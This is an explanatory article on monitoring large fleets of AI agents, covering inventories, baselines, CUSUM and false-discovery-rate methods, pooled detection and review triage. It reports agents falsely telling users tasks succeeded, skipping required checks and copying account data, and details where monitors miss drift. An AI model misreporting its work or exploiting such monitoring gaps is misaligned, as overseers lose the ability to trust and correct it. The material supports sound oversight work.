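# Monitoring many AI agents across an organisation: finding which have changed and deciding which to review

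## What an agent fleet is and what counts as a change

An AI *agent* consists of an AI model and its instructions, tools and permissions. The model uses the tools to pursue a task over several steps. A customer-support agent, for instance, reads a complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the customer is owed a refund and issues it. A *fleet* is all the agents an organisation runs, whoever built them. Monitoring a fleet means measuring how the agents behave in use, finding out which have changed, and deciding which changes a person should review. It is one branch of what *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) calls post-deployment monitoring, meaning any measurement of an AI system after it has gone into at least partial operation. That report, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87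 papers. It describes a young field in which practitioners still ask what they should measure.

An organisation might run 1,000 agents, of which 600 answer customers, 300 write and test code, and 100 process invoices and payments. If each agent works through 40 sessions a day (a session is one task from start to finish) and a person needs five minutes to read the record of one, reading everything would take about 3,300 hours a day, which would occupy about 550 people full time. Five minutes is probably too low, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details of an agent's run as dense, lengthy and spread across several components that can change or disappear.

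One number for the whole fleet would hide too much, although it would be much easier to watch. Suppose every agent makes a serious error in 2% of its sessions, and one morning a single payments agent's rate jumps to 40%, or 16 of its 40 daily sessions. The fleet's error rate rises from 2% to 2.04%. With 40,000 sessions a day, chance alone typically moves that rate by about 0.07 points either way, so nobody would notice the change.

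The same thing can happen inside one agent's average. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a hypothetical mean accuracy of 87% that handles routine tasks well but fails unpredictably on complex ones, where the risk is highest. Routine tasks are frequent, so they dominate the mean. An organisation has to measure each agent separately and, if an agent does mixed work, each kind of task too.

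### Changes of configuration and changes of behaviour

An agent's configuration consists of its model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and the memory it carries over from earlier work. Unlike the other components, memory can grow as the agent works, without anyone editing it. An agent's behaviour is what it does. An organisation can track which tools the agent calls, how often it refuses a request or escalates one to a person, how many errors it makes, what it costs and which data it accesses.

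Configuration and behaviour don't always change together, so a log of updates isn't enough to identify which agents behave differently. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) swapped the model underneath an agent and kept its persona, memory and rules the same. They used three models and 96 workplace scenarios, most of which put the agent under pressure to break a rule, and a separate model judged which option the agent chose. An unchanged agent gives slightly different results each time, so they also ran each one twice, and the repeat runs differed by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Swapping between GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the rate of rule-following by 0.7 points, which is within the range of the repeat runs. Swaps involving Gemma4-31B changed it by 3.3 and 2.5 points.

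These effects are small. The 2.5-point result is barely statistically significant, and the data for the quiet pair are still compatible with a shift of up to 3.5 points. The result for the agents' own predictions is firmer, since every model in every run promised strong compliance when asked beforehand. On this evidence, asking an agent about its rules is a poor way to find out whether it has changed.

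The effects of editing other parts of a configuration are just as hard to predict from the edit itself. When Kang and colleagues removed the persona and the memory, Gemma's rate of following the rules fell by 5.8 points, while the other two models showed no significant difference. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that alters the servers from which agents get their tools, found that adding tools and rewriting tool descriptions were among the changes that reduced agents' performance most. Removing tools had little effect, though someone reading the update log would probably have expected the opposite pattern.

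An agent's behaviour can also change while the organisation's records stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that produced a strong effect with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026, but no effect in any of eight runs with the same version name in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced model update, though that is an outside inference based on one case.

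The tools an agent uses can also change. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built small calendar, task-list and mail services and altered one detail of each without notice. In one run, the calendar renamed the field "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had scheduled a meeting before repeated its old call. The service accepted the call but ignored the unknown field, and the agent told the user that the meeting was arranged, although nobody had been invited. With complete documentation available, agents new to the task succeeded in 88–100% of cases after such changes, while agents with earlier experience succeeded in 26–49%. The experienced agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs.

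In a fleet, this means that two agents with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions can behave differently because one has an older memory, and an error count based on the agents' own reports will miss the difference. Xu and colleagues designed their services to accept incorrect requests without an error message, and a stricter service would expose the problem immediately. But they also cite a test in which four of five commercial interfaces ignored an unknown parameter, so the design is plausible.

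*Drift* is a change in behaviour that nobody decided on, whether or not it does harm. If a coding agent starts running its tests twice, the drift costs a little money but does no damage. If a support agent stops checking orders before it pays refunds, the organisation loses money. Deliberate changes can also be harmless or harmful. The finance team may tell its agents to escalate more invoices, after which escalations triple as planned. Or an owner may give a payments agent access to the full archive to save time, and the agent begins copying account numbers into its notes. Measurement can show that behaviour has changed, but to learn whether anybody wanted the change, someone has to ask the people responsible.

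### One model update through the five stages

Fleet monitoring has five stages: keep an inventory, measure each agent against a baseline, combine the signals, rank the cases, then review them and feed the verdicts back. Following one update through all five stages shows how they depend on each other.

Suppose a platform team moves 200 of an organisation's 600 support agents to a newer version of their model by changing one line of settings. The new version calls the order-lookup tool less often. This is harmless for 170 of the agents, because the order details are already in the conversation. The other 30 issue refunds, and they begin to pay some of them without checking that the customer bought anything. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found across several model families that a new version can raise average accuracy and still fail on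 individual cases that the old one got right. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a newer model keeps or improves whatever the old one could do, though *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) notes that upgrades like this are common practice and rest on that assumption.

The *inventory* is the record of which agents exist, who owns each, what version it runs and what it may do. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports near-universal agreement among practitioners that such a record has to come first. The inventory should also distinguish between agents that share a design. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving every running instance an identifier and a named owner. With such an inventory, the platform team can list the 200 agents and their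 owners in a minute.

Agents missing from the inventory are also missing from the later stages of monitoring. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) covers agents that run on staff laptops, outside the organisation's infrastructure, and are often introduced by the people who use them. If the sales department has a dozen unlisted agents of this kind on the same new model, no alert will cover them. Monitoring can also miss agents that are in the inventory. According to Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet*, the manual for one commercial fleet view, agents without a connected logging resource have no health data, and users with different access rights see different fleets.

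A *baseline* is a record of an agent's earlier behaviour, used for comparison with its new behaviour. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends two to four weeks of data for each agent, including how often it picks each tool and how often it escalates. A *change signal* is a measurement suggesting that an agent's configuration or behaviour differs from its baseline, and an *alert* is a change signal that has crossed a threshold and been flagged for attention. By Monday evening, the 200 support agents make fewer order lookups and cost less per session. Anyone who monitored only cost and speed would think the update had succeeded, which is why AWS recommends tracking behavioural measures alongside performance ones.

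Some alerts will be due to chance. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flagged agents that have not changed, and it can get uncomfortably high with 1,000 agents and several measurements of each. An organisation without baselines can only apply the same fixed limits to every agent. A fleet-wide limit of 50 transfers a day would miss a payments agent that has always made three a day and now makes 30.

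How to handle the baselines after the update is less clear. AWS advises renewing them on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development, because a baseline frozen at launch eventually raises flags every day. For the refund agents, though, a weekly window would soon treat unchecked refunds as normal. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, which is to suspend the agent when the provider changes the model, discard its baseline, and let it return only after a fresh validation has produced a new one. Otherwise, the paper warns, the organisation gets false alarms or a false sense of being covered. This approach is safer, but on this Monday it would take a third of the support agents offline. Moving 20 agents first and comparing them with the 180 still on the old version would avoid much of the dilemma, provided the old version remains available.

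Two alerts from each of 200 agents make 400 alerts, which can be combined if they have a common cause. A *shared-cause change* is a change in many agents at once from one source, such as a model update. Nomotic's *Fleet Drift Scopes*, a vendor's documentation, treats several agents drifting in the same direction as a sign of such a change, but presents this as a design idea, not a tested result. A *case* is one or more alerts with a suspected common cause, reviewed together. The 400 alerts share a model version and a starting date, so they become one case. Reviewers get a *fleet summary*, a short report of what changed across the fleet, with links to the underlying records. Monday's summary has two lines: 200 support agents check orders less often since the model change, and one finance agent has opened payroll files for the first time.

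Alerts can be grouped too little or too much. Without any grouping, 200 owners each receive a small, dull alert about their own agent, and most of them close it. Grouping by date alone hides the payroll alert in the case about the model update. The same update can also affect agents differently. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* measured how often newer versions of models that judge search results lost something their predecessors could do. For one recent update, the rate was 2.3% with one set of instructions, but a different set gave much higher rates across nearly all model families. So the case about the 200 agents needs splitting by what the agents do, or the 30 that pay refunds will look no worse than the rest.

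*Triage* is the sorting of alerts or cases into those to review now, later or not at all. It is needed because *review capacity*, the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a given time, is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that sends one reviewer five hundred actions a day provides more oversight than one that sends five, but leads to a worse outcome. This argument relies on *alert fatigue*, the decline in attention and response when people receive many alerts, most of them unimportant. The paper's results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum load per reviewer and, once the queue exceeds it, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

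To order the queue, Boston and colleagues score each failure by its severity, its probability and how widely it spreads, on a four-level scale adapted from a US military safety standard. In a trial on an artificial test system for auditing documents, fixed rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automatic tracking and 243 to people, which is about the reduction a large fleet would need. However, the same monitors could not distinguish runs with deliberately planted errors from clean runs. The trial therefore shows that the rules reduced the workload, but not whether the 243 were the right ones to read.

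In the example, the 30 refund agents rank first because money is leaving the company, and the payroll alert comes next because of the data involved. The 170 harmless agents can wait. If the organisation had ranked by the number of agents affected, the payroll alert would have come last. The organisation should also reserve some review capacity for *random audit*, the review of agents or sessions chosen by chance, regardless of their score. Ranking only sorts what the signals have already detected, so an agent that has gone wrong without triggering any of them would otherwise be found only by luck or through a complaint.

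During review, a person opens the sessions and decides what happened. On Tuesday a reviewer confirms that the refund agents are paying without checks, so she returns them to the old model version and makes the order lookup compulsory. She accepts the change in the other 170 and starts new baselines for them. The payroll alert came from an assignment that the owner gave the agent but never recorded, so she corrects the inventory. She must have the authority to do all this. Reid and colleagues list the powers a reviewer needs, including stopping an agent, withdrawing its tools and undoing its actions. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report said it was unclear what the plan is after someone detects an anomaly.

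The earlier stages also need the reviewers' verdicts. Without them, the 170 harmless agents raise the same alerts on Wednesday and Thursday, and the reviewers get used to closing alerts unread. If the refund agents' alerts are among those closed, the rolling baseline absorbs the new behaviour within a couple of weeks, and their alerts stop while the unchecked refunds continue.

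## Statistical theory: telling real change from chance

On any given day most agents in a fleet haven't changed, so even a good test produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of an organisation's 1,000 agents have changed, and a daily test catches 80% of changed agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 8 of the 10 changed agents and about 10 of the 990 others, so about 45% of the flags are right. If only one agent had changed, about 7% would be right.

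More generally, let π be the share of agents that have changed, s the share of changed agents that the test catches, and a the share of unchanged agents that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)a)

When change is rare, the false-flag rate, a, affects the share of correct flags much more than the detection rate, s, does. In the example, catching every changed agent would raise that share only from 45% to 50%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 89%.

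Testing more metrics produces more false flags. Suppose the organisation tests tool use, refusals, escalations, errors and cost separately, each with a 1% false-flag rate. If the five metrics are independent, an unchanged agent has a 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, chance of failing at least one test. That produces about 49 false flags a day, and if detection stays at 80%, only 14% of flagged agents have changed. Using five metrics would probably catch more of the changed agents, but even perfect detection would raise that share only to 17%.

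A simple way to reduce false flags is to act only on agents that the single-metric test flags two days running. The organisation still catches 6.4 of the 10 changed agents on average, and false flags fall from about 10 to 0.1. These figures assume that a chance fluctuation on Monday has gone by Tuesday, which often won't be true. The rule also ignores readings below the limit, so an agent that stays just under it every day for a month is never flagged, although thirty high readings in a row are very unlikely to be chance.

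### Adding up the evidence about one agent

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, makes use of those near misses. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control, and Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, survey the methods that grew out of it. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be successive readings from one agent, such as the number of tool calls in each session. Let f₀(X) be the probability of a reading X if the agent is unchanged, and f₁(X) its probability after the change that the organisation is looking for. The procedure keeps a running score W, which starts at W₀ = 0:

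Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ)])

The logarithm (natural, here and below) is positive when a reading fits a changed agent better than an unchanged one, and negative otherwise. Without the zero, months of normal behaviour would push the score far down, and it would have to climb back up before the procedure could detect a later change. The procedure raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

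For example, suppose the readings are scaled so that an unchanged agent has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and we want to detect a rise of 0.5 in the mean. If the readings follow a normal distribution, each reading X adds 0.5X − 0.125 to the score. Starting from zero, readings of 1.1, −0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 take the score to 0.425, 0.1, 0.425 and 1.05. None of these readings is unusual on its own, but after a rise of 0.5 the score climbs by an average of 0.125 per reading, whereas before the rise it tends to fall towards zero at the same rate.

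The threshold depends on how many false alarms the organisation will accept. The *average run length* to a false alarm, γ, is the expected number of readings before an alarm if the agent never changes. Setting b = log γ guarantees a run length of at least γ, so a false alarm at most once per 1,000 readings requires a threshold of 6.9. The average delay between a change and its detection is then approximately

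log(γ) / I

where I is the average evidence that each reading adds after the change. Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀. For a shift of μ standard deviations it equals μ²/2, which is 0.125 in the example. With γ = 1,000 the delay is about 55 readings, and with γ = 100,000 it is about 92.

This trade-off is worthwhile for a large fleet. At 40,000 sessions a day and one reading per session, γ = 1,000 allows up to 40 false alarms a day across the fleet, while γ = 100,000 allows at most two in five days. This hundredfold reduction lengthens the delay by 37 readings, which an agent with 40 sessions a day produces in less than a day. The delay depends much more on the size of the shift, and becomes four times as long when the shift is halved.

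The formula is an approximation for large γ. When Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of 0.5, the delay rose linearly with log γ, at the slope the formula predicts. The estimate of 37 extra readings is therefore more reliable than the estimates of 55 and 92. For large γ, no other procedure can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay at the same run length. By comparison, a fixed limit on single readings, set to give one false alarm per 1,000 readings, would take about 200 readings to catch the same shift.

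CUSUM also works for readings that are either right or wrong. With the threshold for γ = 100,000, it would detect the payments agent's jump in error rate from 2% to 40% after about 13 sessions, or a third of a day. If the rate only doubled to 4%, detection would take about 1,450 sessions, or 36 days. Both figures depend on the organisation having specified the right f₁ in advance. When it can't, one option in the survey is to estimate the size of the change from a sliding window of recent readings.

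### Limiting the share of false flags

CUSUM limits how often each agent triggers a false alarm, but reviewers also care about what share of the alerts they receive are false, which depends on all the agents together. For this reason, Lu, Chen and Li (2022) argue in *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* that running a separate detector on each data stream (here, the sequence of readings from one agent) is often a bad idea.

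The standard way to limit the false discovery rate is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It has four steps:

1. Compute a p-value for each agent, which is the probability that an unchanged agent would produce a result at least as unusual as the one observed.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest with kα/m, where m is the number of agents and α the target false discovery rate.
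4. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit, and flag the k agents with the smallest p-values.

With 1,000 agents and a 10% target, the limits are 0.0001 for the smallest p-value, 0.0002 for the next, and 0.001 for the tenth. If the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.0008 and all larger ones exceed their limits, the procedure flags the ten agents with the smallest p-values. This includes the seventh, even if its p-value is 0.00075, slightly above its own limit of 0.0007.

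Among 1,000 unchanged agents, about one will have a p-value below 0.001 by chance. If ten agents are below 0.001, roughly one of them is there by chance, which is the 10% that the organisation accepts. If only one agent is below 0.001, it may well be there by chance, so the procedure requires a smaller p-value before flagging it.

Reducing false flags also means missing more real changes. If the test results in the base-rate example follow a normal distribution, the procedure would flag about five agents, of which four or five would really have changed. The original test flagged 18, of which eight had really changed. Which list is better depends on how much harm a missed change would do. Ranking agents by how serious the consequences would be is a separate problem.

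The 10% is an average over many days. On days when no agent has changed, every flag is false, so the guarantee means that the procedure flags no agents on at least nine in ten of those days, on average. The original proof requires the p-values to be independent, and later versions allow them to depend on one another in certain positive ways.

### Repeated looks at the whole fleet

Benjamini and Hochberg designed their procedure for one batch of tests, but a fleet monitor runs a new batch every day. If an unchanged agent has a 1% chance of a false flag each day, and the days are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one within 100 days. False flags also accumulate under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Over 100 days when no agent has changed, a 10% daily chance of any false flag allows about ten days with false flags.

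Reviewers also look when an alarm is raised. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any procedure with a finite average run length then has a false discovery rate of 100% in the worst case. Such a procedure eventually raises an alarm even when no agent has changed, and every agent it lists at that moment is a false discovery. A longer wait for the first alarm doesn't lower this worst-case rate.

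An organisation could require ordinary control of the false discovery rate at every moment, indefinitely. Halme and Koivunen describe procedures with a closely related guarantee, whose thresholds rise over time. A change in the second year would then take longer to detect than the same change in the first month, which is hard to justify for agents that keep working and receiving updates.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise, the *error over patience*, which is the error rate divided by the expected length of monitoring. If this ratio is at most α, then anyone who checks the results after an expected B readings or fewer faces a false discovery rate of at most αB, however they decide when to check. To keep the rate at or below 5% over an expected 400 readings, the organisation sets α to 0.05/400.

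Their method works like a series of bets. At each reading, a bettor stakes a new pound on the claim that the agent has just changed, and leaves all earlier stakes in play. Each reading multiplies every stake by f₁/f₀. If the agent is unchanged, the bets are fair, so the total after t readings is t pounds on average. A much larger total is evidence of change. The procedure finds the largest r for which the r-th largest total among all K agents is at least K/(αr), then flags the r agents with the largest totals. With 100 agents and the α above, one agent needs a total of 800,000 to be flagged alone, but if ten agents each reach 80,000, the procedure flags all ten.

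The paper shows the trade-off by simulating 100 independent streams of 400 readings each. Either no stream changes, or 10 or 50 streams shift by 0.5 standard deviations after the 100th reading.

| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changes | Readings needed to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Readings needed to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, adjusted only for time | 97% | 61 | 68 |
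| One strict threshold for all streams | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Threshold that falls with the number of flags | 3% | 85 | 77 |

Separate detectors are fastest, but they raise a false alarm in nearly every quiet run. Lowering the threshold as more streams cross it recovers much of the time lost to a single strict threshold, especially when many streams change. Monitoring more agents also adds only a moderate delay. With a single strict threshold, going from one agent to 1,000 adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the evidence needed from each agent, which takes about 55 more readings for this shift.

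Dandapanthula and Ramdas also tested a rule that limits the false discovery rate to 5% at any fixed time. When 50 of the 100 streams changed after the 100th reading, the false discovery rate at the rule's first report was 62%. Many of those first reports were false alarms that occurred by chance before any stream had changed. These results come from simulations with a known shift, so they support the argument about when people look but don't predict error rates for real agents.

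A fleet also gains and loses agents. Lee, Chen and Li (2025) allow for this in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, provided the fleet has a maximum size and nobody uses future readings to decide which agents to run. They divide the betting total by t, so that it averages at most 1 for an unchanged agent, and then apply the same kind of ranked rule. Their guarantee holds at each date fixed in advance, so it suits a fleet summary sent every Monday. A system that pages someone at the first alarm needs the guarantee of Dandapanthula and Ramdas.

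All of these methods limit false flags. An organisation might care more about how many of the agents still in service have changed. *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (Chen and Li, 2019) limits that share. Its main example is a pool of exam questions, some of which leak to future candidates. The method computes each stream's probability of having changed, sorts the streams from lowest probability to highest, and keeps as many as it can, starting from the lowest, while their average probability stays within the limit. If five agents have probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 60% and the limit is 5%, the first four average 4.25% and stay in service. Adding the fifth would raise the average to 15.4%, so the method removes it.

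Chen and Li prove that, among all rules that respect the limit, theirs keeps the most streams running at every point in time. The proof assumes that the streams are statistically identical, that they change independently, and that the organisation knows how likely changes are and what they look like. An agent fleet meets none of these assumptions well. The paper gives an example of four dissimilar streams for which no rule is best at all times. Removal is also permanent in their model, so the pool eventually empties, whereas an organisation would repair its agents and return them to service.

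Aiming for no changed agents is unrealistic in a large fleet. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% probability of having changed, the probability that at least one has changed is 63%. Lu and colleagues therefore include a measure that allows a small number of missed changes and limits the probability of exceeding that number.

### Why agent data are harder

Most of this theory assumes plentiful, independent readings and a known baseline. Agents often provide none of these. A delay of 92 readings is just over two days for an agent with 40 sessions a day, but seven months for one that prepares three reports a week. No choice of threshold solves this, because even lowering γ from 100,000 to 1,000 would leave the second agent with a delay of over four months. For agents that run this rarely, the organisation has to look for larger changes, take more informative measurements from each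 session, or read the sessions.

Having few sessions also makes the baseline less reliable. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) describes the effect of estimation error on monitoring as profound, because the average run length then depends on which readings went into the baseline. Suppose the threshold of the CUSUM above is set to give one false alarm per 1,000 readings when the baseline mean is exact. A mean estimated from 25 sessions is typically wrong by 0.2 standard deviations. By a standard approximation, false alarms then come about every 135 readings if the estimate is too low, or about every 16,000 if it is too high, in which case real changes also take longer to detect. AWS's two-week minimum gives a busy agent 560 sessions, but even then the average interval between false alarms typically ranges from about 600 to 1,700 readings.

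Self-starting versions of CUSUM avoid the long baseline period by updating their estimates as readings arrive. According to *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019), their run length equals that of a procedure with a known baseline. But this is an average over all possible early readings. The paper also describes the objection that two users of the same method can have different false-alarm rates because their first few readings differed. With 1,000 agents, some will have had unrepresentative early readings, so an agent that keeps triggering alerts may just have a bad baseline.

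Some measurements are impractical to take in every session, for instance when a second model has to grade the work. Nitzan, Halme and Koivunen (2020), in *Bayesian Methods for Multiple Change-Point Detection with Reduced Communication*, observe only the streams with the highest probability of having changed. They show that this can keep the false discovery rate under its limit, with a detection delay that doesn't grow indefinitely as streams are added. However, the monitor may keep measuring the same few streams. Halme and Koivunen describe a correction that slightly raises the score of each unobserved stream at every step until it is observed.

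An agent's overall rates can also change because its workload does. Suppose a support agent escalates 5% of routine questions and 30% of complaints. If complaints rise from 10% to 40% of its work after a faulty product launch, its escalation rate doubles from 7.5% to 15%, even though it treats each kind of request as before. Comparing complaints only with earlier complaints removes this false signal, but it also splits the sessions into smaller groups, so real changes take longer to detect. An organisation should therefore split the work only where the kinds of task really differ.

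Sessions also influence each other. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a language model's outputs aren't independent because prompts, retrieved documents, tools and user feedback link one interaction to the next. An agent that saves a mistaken note in its memory may repeat the mistake in the next 20 sessions. CUSUM would count these repeats as 20 pieces of evidence, although they are closer to one. Xie suggests testing whether the distribution of a reading has changed given everything that came before it. This approach is right in principle, but it requires a good model of how an unchanged agent responds to its own history, and Xie's article proposes it without experiments.

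The guarantees of Lee and colleagues and of Dandapanthula and Ramdas still hold when agents' readings are correlated, as long as each agent's score remains a fair bet given the other agents' readings so far. In one simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas used correlated streams with occasional extreme values, and multiplied an agent's stake by 1.5 for a reading above its normal centre and by 0.5 for one below. This method requires a known centre and symmetric noise, but not an exact f₀ or f₁. When nothing had changed, false alarms at reading 200 were still very rare. But the guarantee fails if, for example, a busy Monday raises all agents' readings above their usual centre, because the bets are then no longer fair.

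Slow drift can go unnoticed when each day is compared with a recent average. Suppose an agent's behaviour moves by 0.02 standard deviations a day, and the organisation compares each day with the average of the previous 28, a rolling baseline. Once the drift has lasted 28 days, the difference stays at about 0.29 standard deviations. After 100 days the agent is two standard deviations from where it began, but the daily comparison still shows 0.29. A baseline frozen at launch would show the whole movement, but also every legitimate change since then. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found this trade-off in simulations of agents that learn from each other, and conjectured that no monitor can avoid it. In practice, it helps to use the rolling baseline for daily alerts and the frozen one for occasional checks on how far an agent has moved. A person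 then has to judge whether the movement was wanted.

### Finding a change that many agents share

A shared-cause change can be too small to detect in any single agent and still be obvious in the group. Suppose a model update shifts a daily measurement by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 200 support agents. A test with a 1% false-flag rate would flag about four agents a day instead of the two it normally flags by chance, and nobody would notice the difference. But if the organisation adds up the 200 measurements, the shifts accumulate faster than the noise. The sum is 0.3 × √200, or 4.2, of its own standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 days.

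Chen and Li prove an extreme version of this result. If all streams change at the same moment and are otherwise independent, the delay shrinks to a single reading as the number of streams grows.

Pooling works this well only if the agents' measurements are independent, and within one organisation they rarely are. Suppose the 200 agents' measurements have a correlation of just 0.1, because they all face the same customers and the same slow order system. The noise they share doesn't average out, and the pooled signal falls from 4.2 standard deviations to 0.9. A day when conditions are bad for every agent then looks the same as a faulty update.

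A comparison group solves much of this problem. In the example from the previous section, 400 other support agents still use the old model version. If the shared disturbance affects both groups equally, subtracting the old group's average from the new group's average removes it and brings the signal back up to about 3.7 standard deviations. This is a strong statistical reason to roll out updates in stages, because once all 600 agents have moved, the organisation can only compare them with their own past, when the customers were different.

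The organisation also has to know which agents to pool. Any subset might share a cause, and Halme and Koivunen point out that K streams have 2ᴷ subsets, far too many to test. An inventory reduces these to a few dozen plausible groups, such as agents with the same model version, tool or instructions. Each group tested adds another chance of a false flag, but testing 50 groups with an overall false-alarm risk of 1% only requires a p-value below 0.0002 for each. The pooled signal from the independent agents easily meets this threshold. The survey also describes a method that adds up the agents' CUSUM scores instead of their readings, which works well even when an update reaches agents on different days.

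Pooling can also hide a change in one agent, as with the payments agent and the fleet-wide error rate. If one of the 200 agents shifts by five standard deviations, the pooled sum shifts by only 5/√200, or about 0.35, standard deviations of that sum. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If an update makes 100 agents escalate more and the other 100 escalate less, the average may not change.

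No single method is best both when a change affects very few streams and when it affects many. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams and spread a change of fixed total strength over 1, 25, 50 or 100 of them. Methods that suppress weak signals had the shortest detection delays when very few streams changed, while a method that combines weak signals became more competitive as the change spread. They suggest running one of each kind in parallel, though they call the analysis of such combinations an open topic. A fleet monitor therefore needs both individual and pooled tests, with a false-alarm allowance for each.

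After a pooled alarm, reviewers still have to find the affected agents. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, methods that only had to detect a change somewhere usually raised the alarm sooner than methods that had to identify the changed streams. According to their theory, this is because evidence about other agents can't by itself justify flagging an agent that may not have changed. An alarm about the 200 support agents could come within a day of the update, but identifying the 30 that pay refunds without checking would take more sessions from those agents or a separate test of the agents that handle refunds.

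## Theory of the review queue: which agents to check first

A statistical test shows how sure the organisation can be that an agent has changed, but not how much the change matters. Busy agents produce the most readings, so the test soon detects even trivial changes in them with near certainty. Suppose a coding agent starts running its tests twice, which costs an extra $5 a day. After 200 sessions, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. The same morning, a payments agent sends two transfers to an account it has never used. The account may well belong to a new supplier, so the evidence of a change is weak, but the possible loss is large. A list sorted by p-value puts the coding agent first, so a reviewer who follows it spends half an hour confirming a change that was already clear before checking the transfers.

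### Expected loss avoided per minute

Review time is scarce, so the organisation should rank cases by how much loss it expects each minute of review to prevent. This takes four estimates per case: the probability p that the agent is doing harm, the size H of the loss if it is, the share d of that loss that a review now would prevent but a later one would not, and the review time t in minutes. The score is

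pHd / t

The probability of harm is the probability that the agent has changed, multiplied by the probability that such a change is harmful. Statistical certainty that an agent has changed therefore affects only one factor in its score, and that factor can't exceed 1. Going from 90% to 99.9% certainty raises the score by 11%, whereas the possible losses from different agents in a fleet can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

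Suppose case A has a 60% chance of a $1,000 loss and takes 30 minutes to review, while case B has a 5% chance of a $100,000 loss and takes 60 minutes. Only a review now would prevent either loss, so d is 1 for both. A scores 0.6 × 1,000 / 30, or $20 a minute, and B scores 0.05 × 100,000 / 60, or $83 a minute. B comes first, although it is probably harmless. On average, an hour spent on B saves $5,000, while an hour spent on two cases like A saves $1,200.

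Timing can reverse this order. If B's money can only leave in Friday's payment run and today is Monday, a review tomorrow would do just as well. B's d for today is then close to 0, so A goes first.

When the team will get to every case eventually, the order affects only the loss from waiting. Let c be the expected loss for each minute a case waits, and t the number of minutes its review takes. Reviewing A before B makes B wait an extra t_A minutes, which adds an expected loss of c_B × t_A. The reverse order adds c_A × t_B. So A should go first if c_A / t_A is larger than c_B / t_B. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where μ = 1/t is the review rate. According to *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021), the rule gives the lowest expected total loss when each case's c is known.

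The cost of waiting often changes over time. Van Mieghem's generalised version of the rule ranks cases by the current cost of further delay. *LookAhead* (2026) notes that the proof of its optimality covers only a limiting case, in which the team is very busy and growth in the cost of delay never slows. The rule can do badly in other conditions, and *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) gives an example with deadlines. Delaying a case costs nothing before its deadline, so the rule gives the case priority only once the deadline has passed. Friday's payment run would have this problem. *LookAhead* proposes a score that accounts for future costs and reduces to van Mieghem's rule when the look-ahead is zero.

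Harm can also compound, such as when other agents copy a faulty agent's notes. Halme and Koivunen describe an exponential penalty for changes that set off such cascades. If each day of delay does 50% more harm than the day before, five days do about 13 times as much harm in total as one day.

All of these rankings depend on probability estimates, which will often be wrong, particularly for rare events. In the example, no error about A's probability alone can change the order, because A would score only $33 a minute even if its $1,000 loss were certain. But B falls behind A if B's true probability is below 1.2%, about a quarter of the 5% estimate. If that estimate came from finding harm in two of 40 similar cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%, or from $10 to $282 a minute, so it includes values that would put A first.

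Still, wrongly putting B first is the safer mistake. If B's true probability is 1%, an hour spent on it saves $1,000, which is $200 less than the same hour spent on cases like A. If the probability is 5% and the team spends the hour on cases like A instead, the mistake costs $3,800. When two scores are close, putting them in the wrong order makes little difference, so estimates that are right to within a factor of two or three are usually good enough.

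### Risk tiers

Many organisations skip the arithmetic and sort cases into tiers such as low, medium and high. They often use a risk matrix, a table with categories of probability along one side and severity along the other. Case A has a high probability of a small loss and case B has a low probability of a large one, so a simple matrix rates both as medium, although B's expected loss is eight times A's. The matrix also leaves out review time and the loss that delay would cause.

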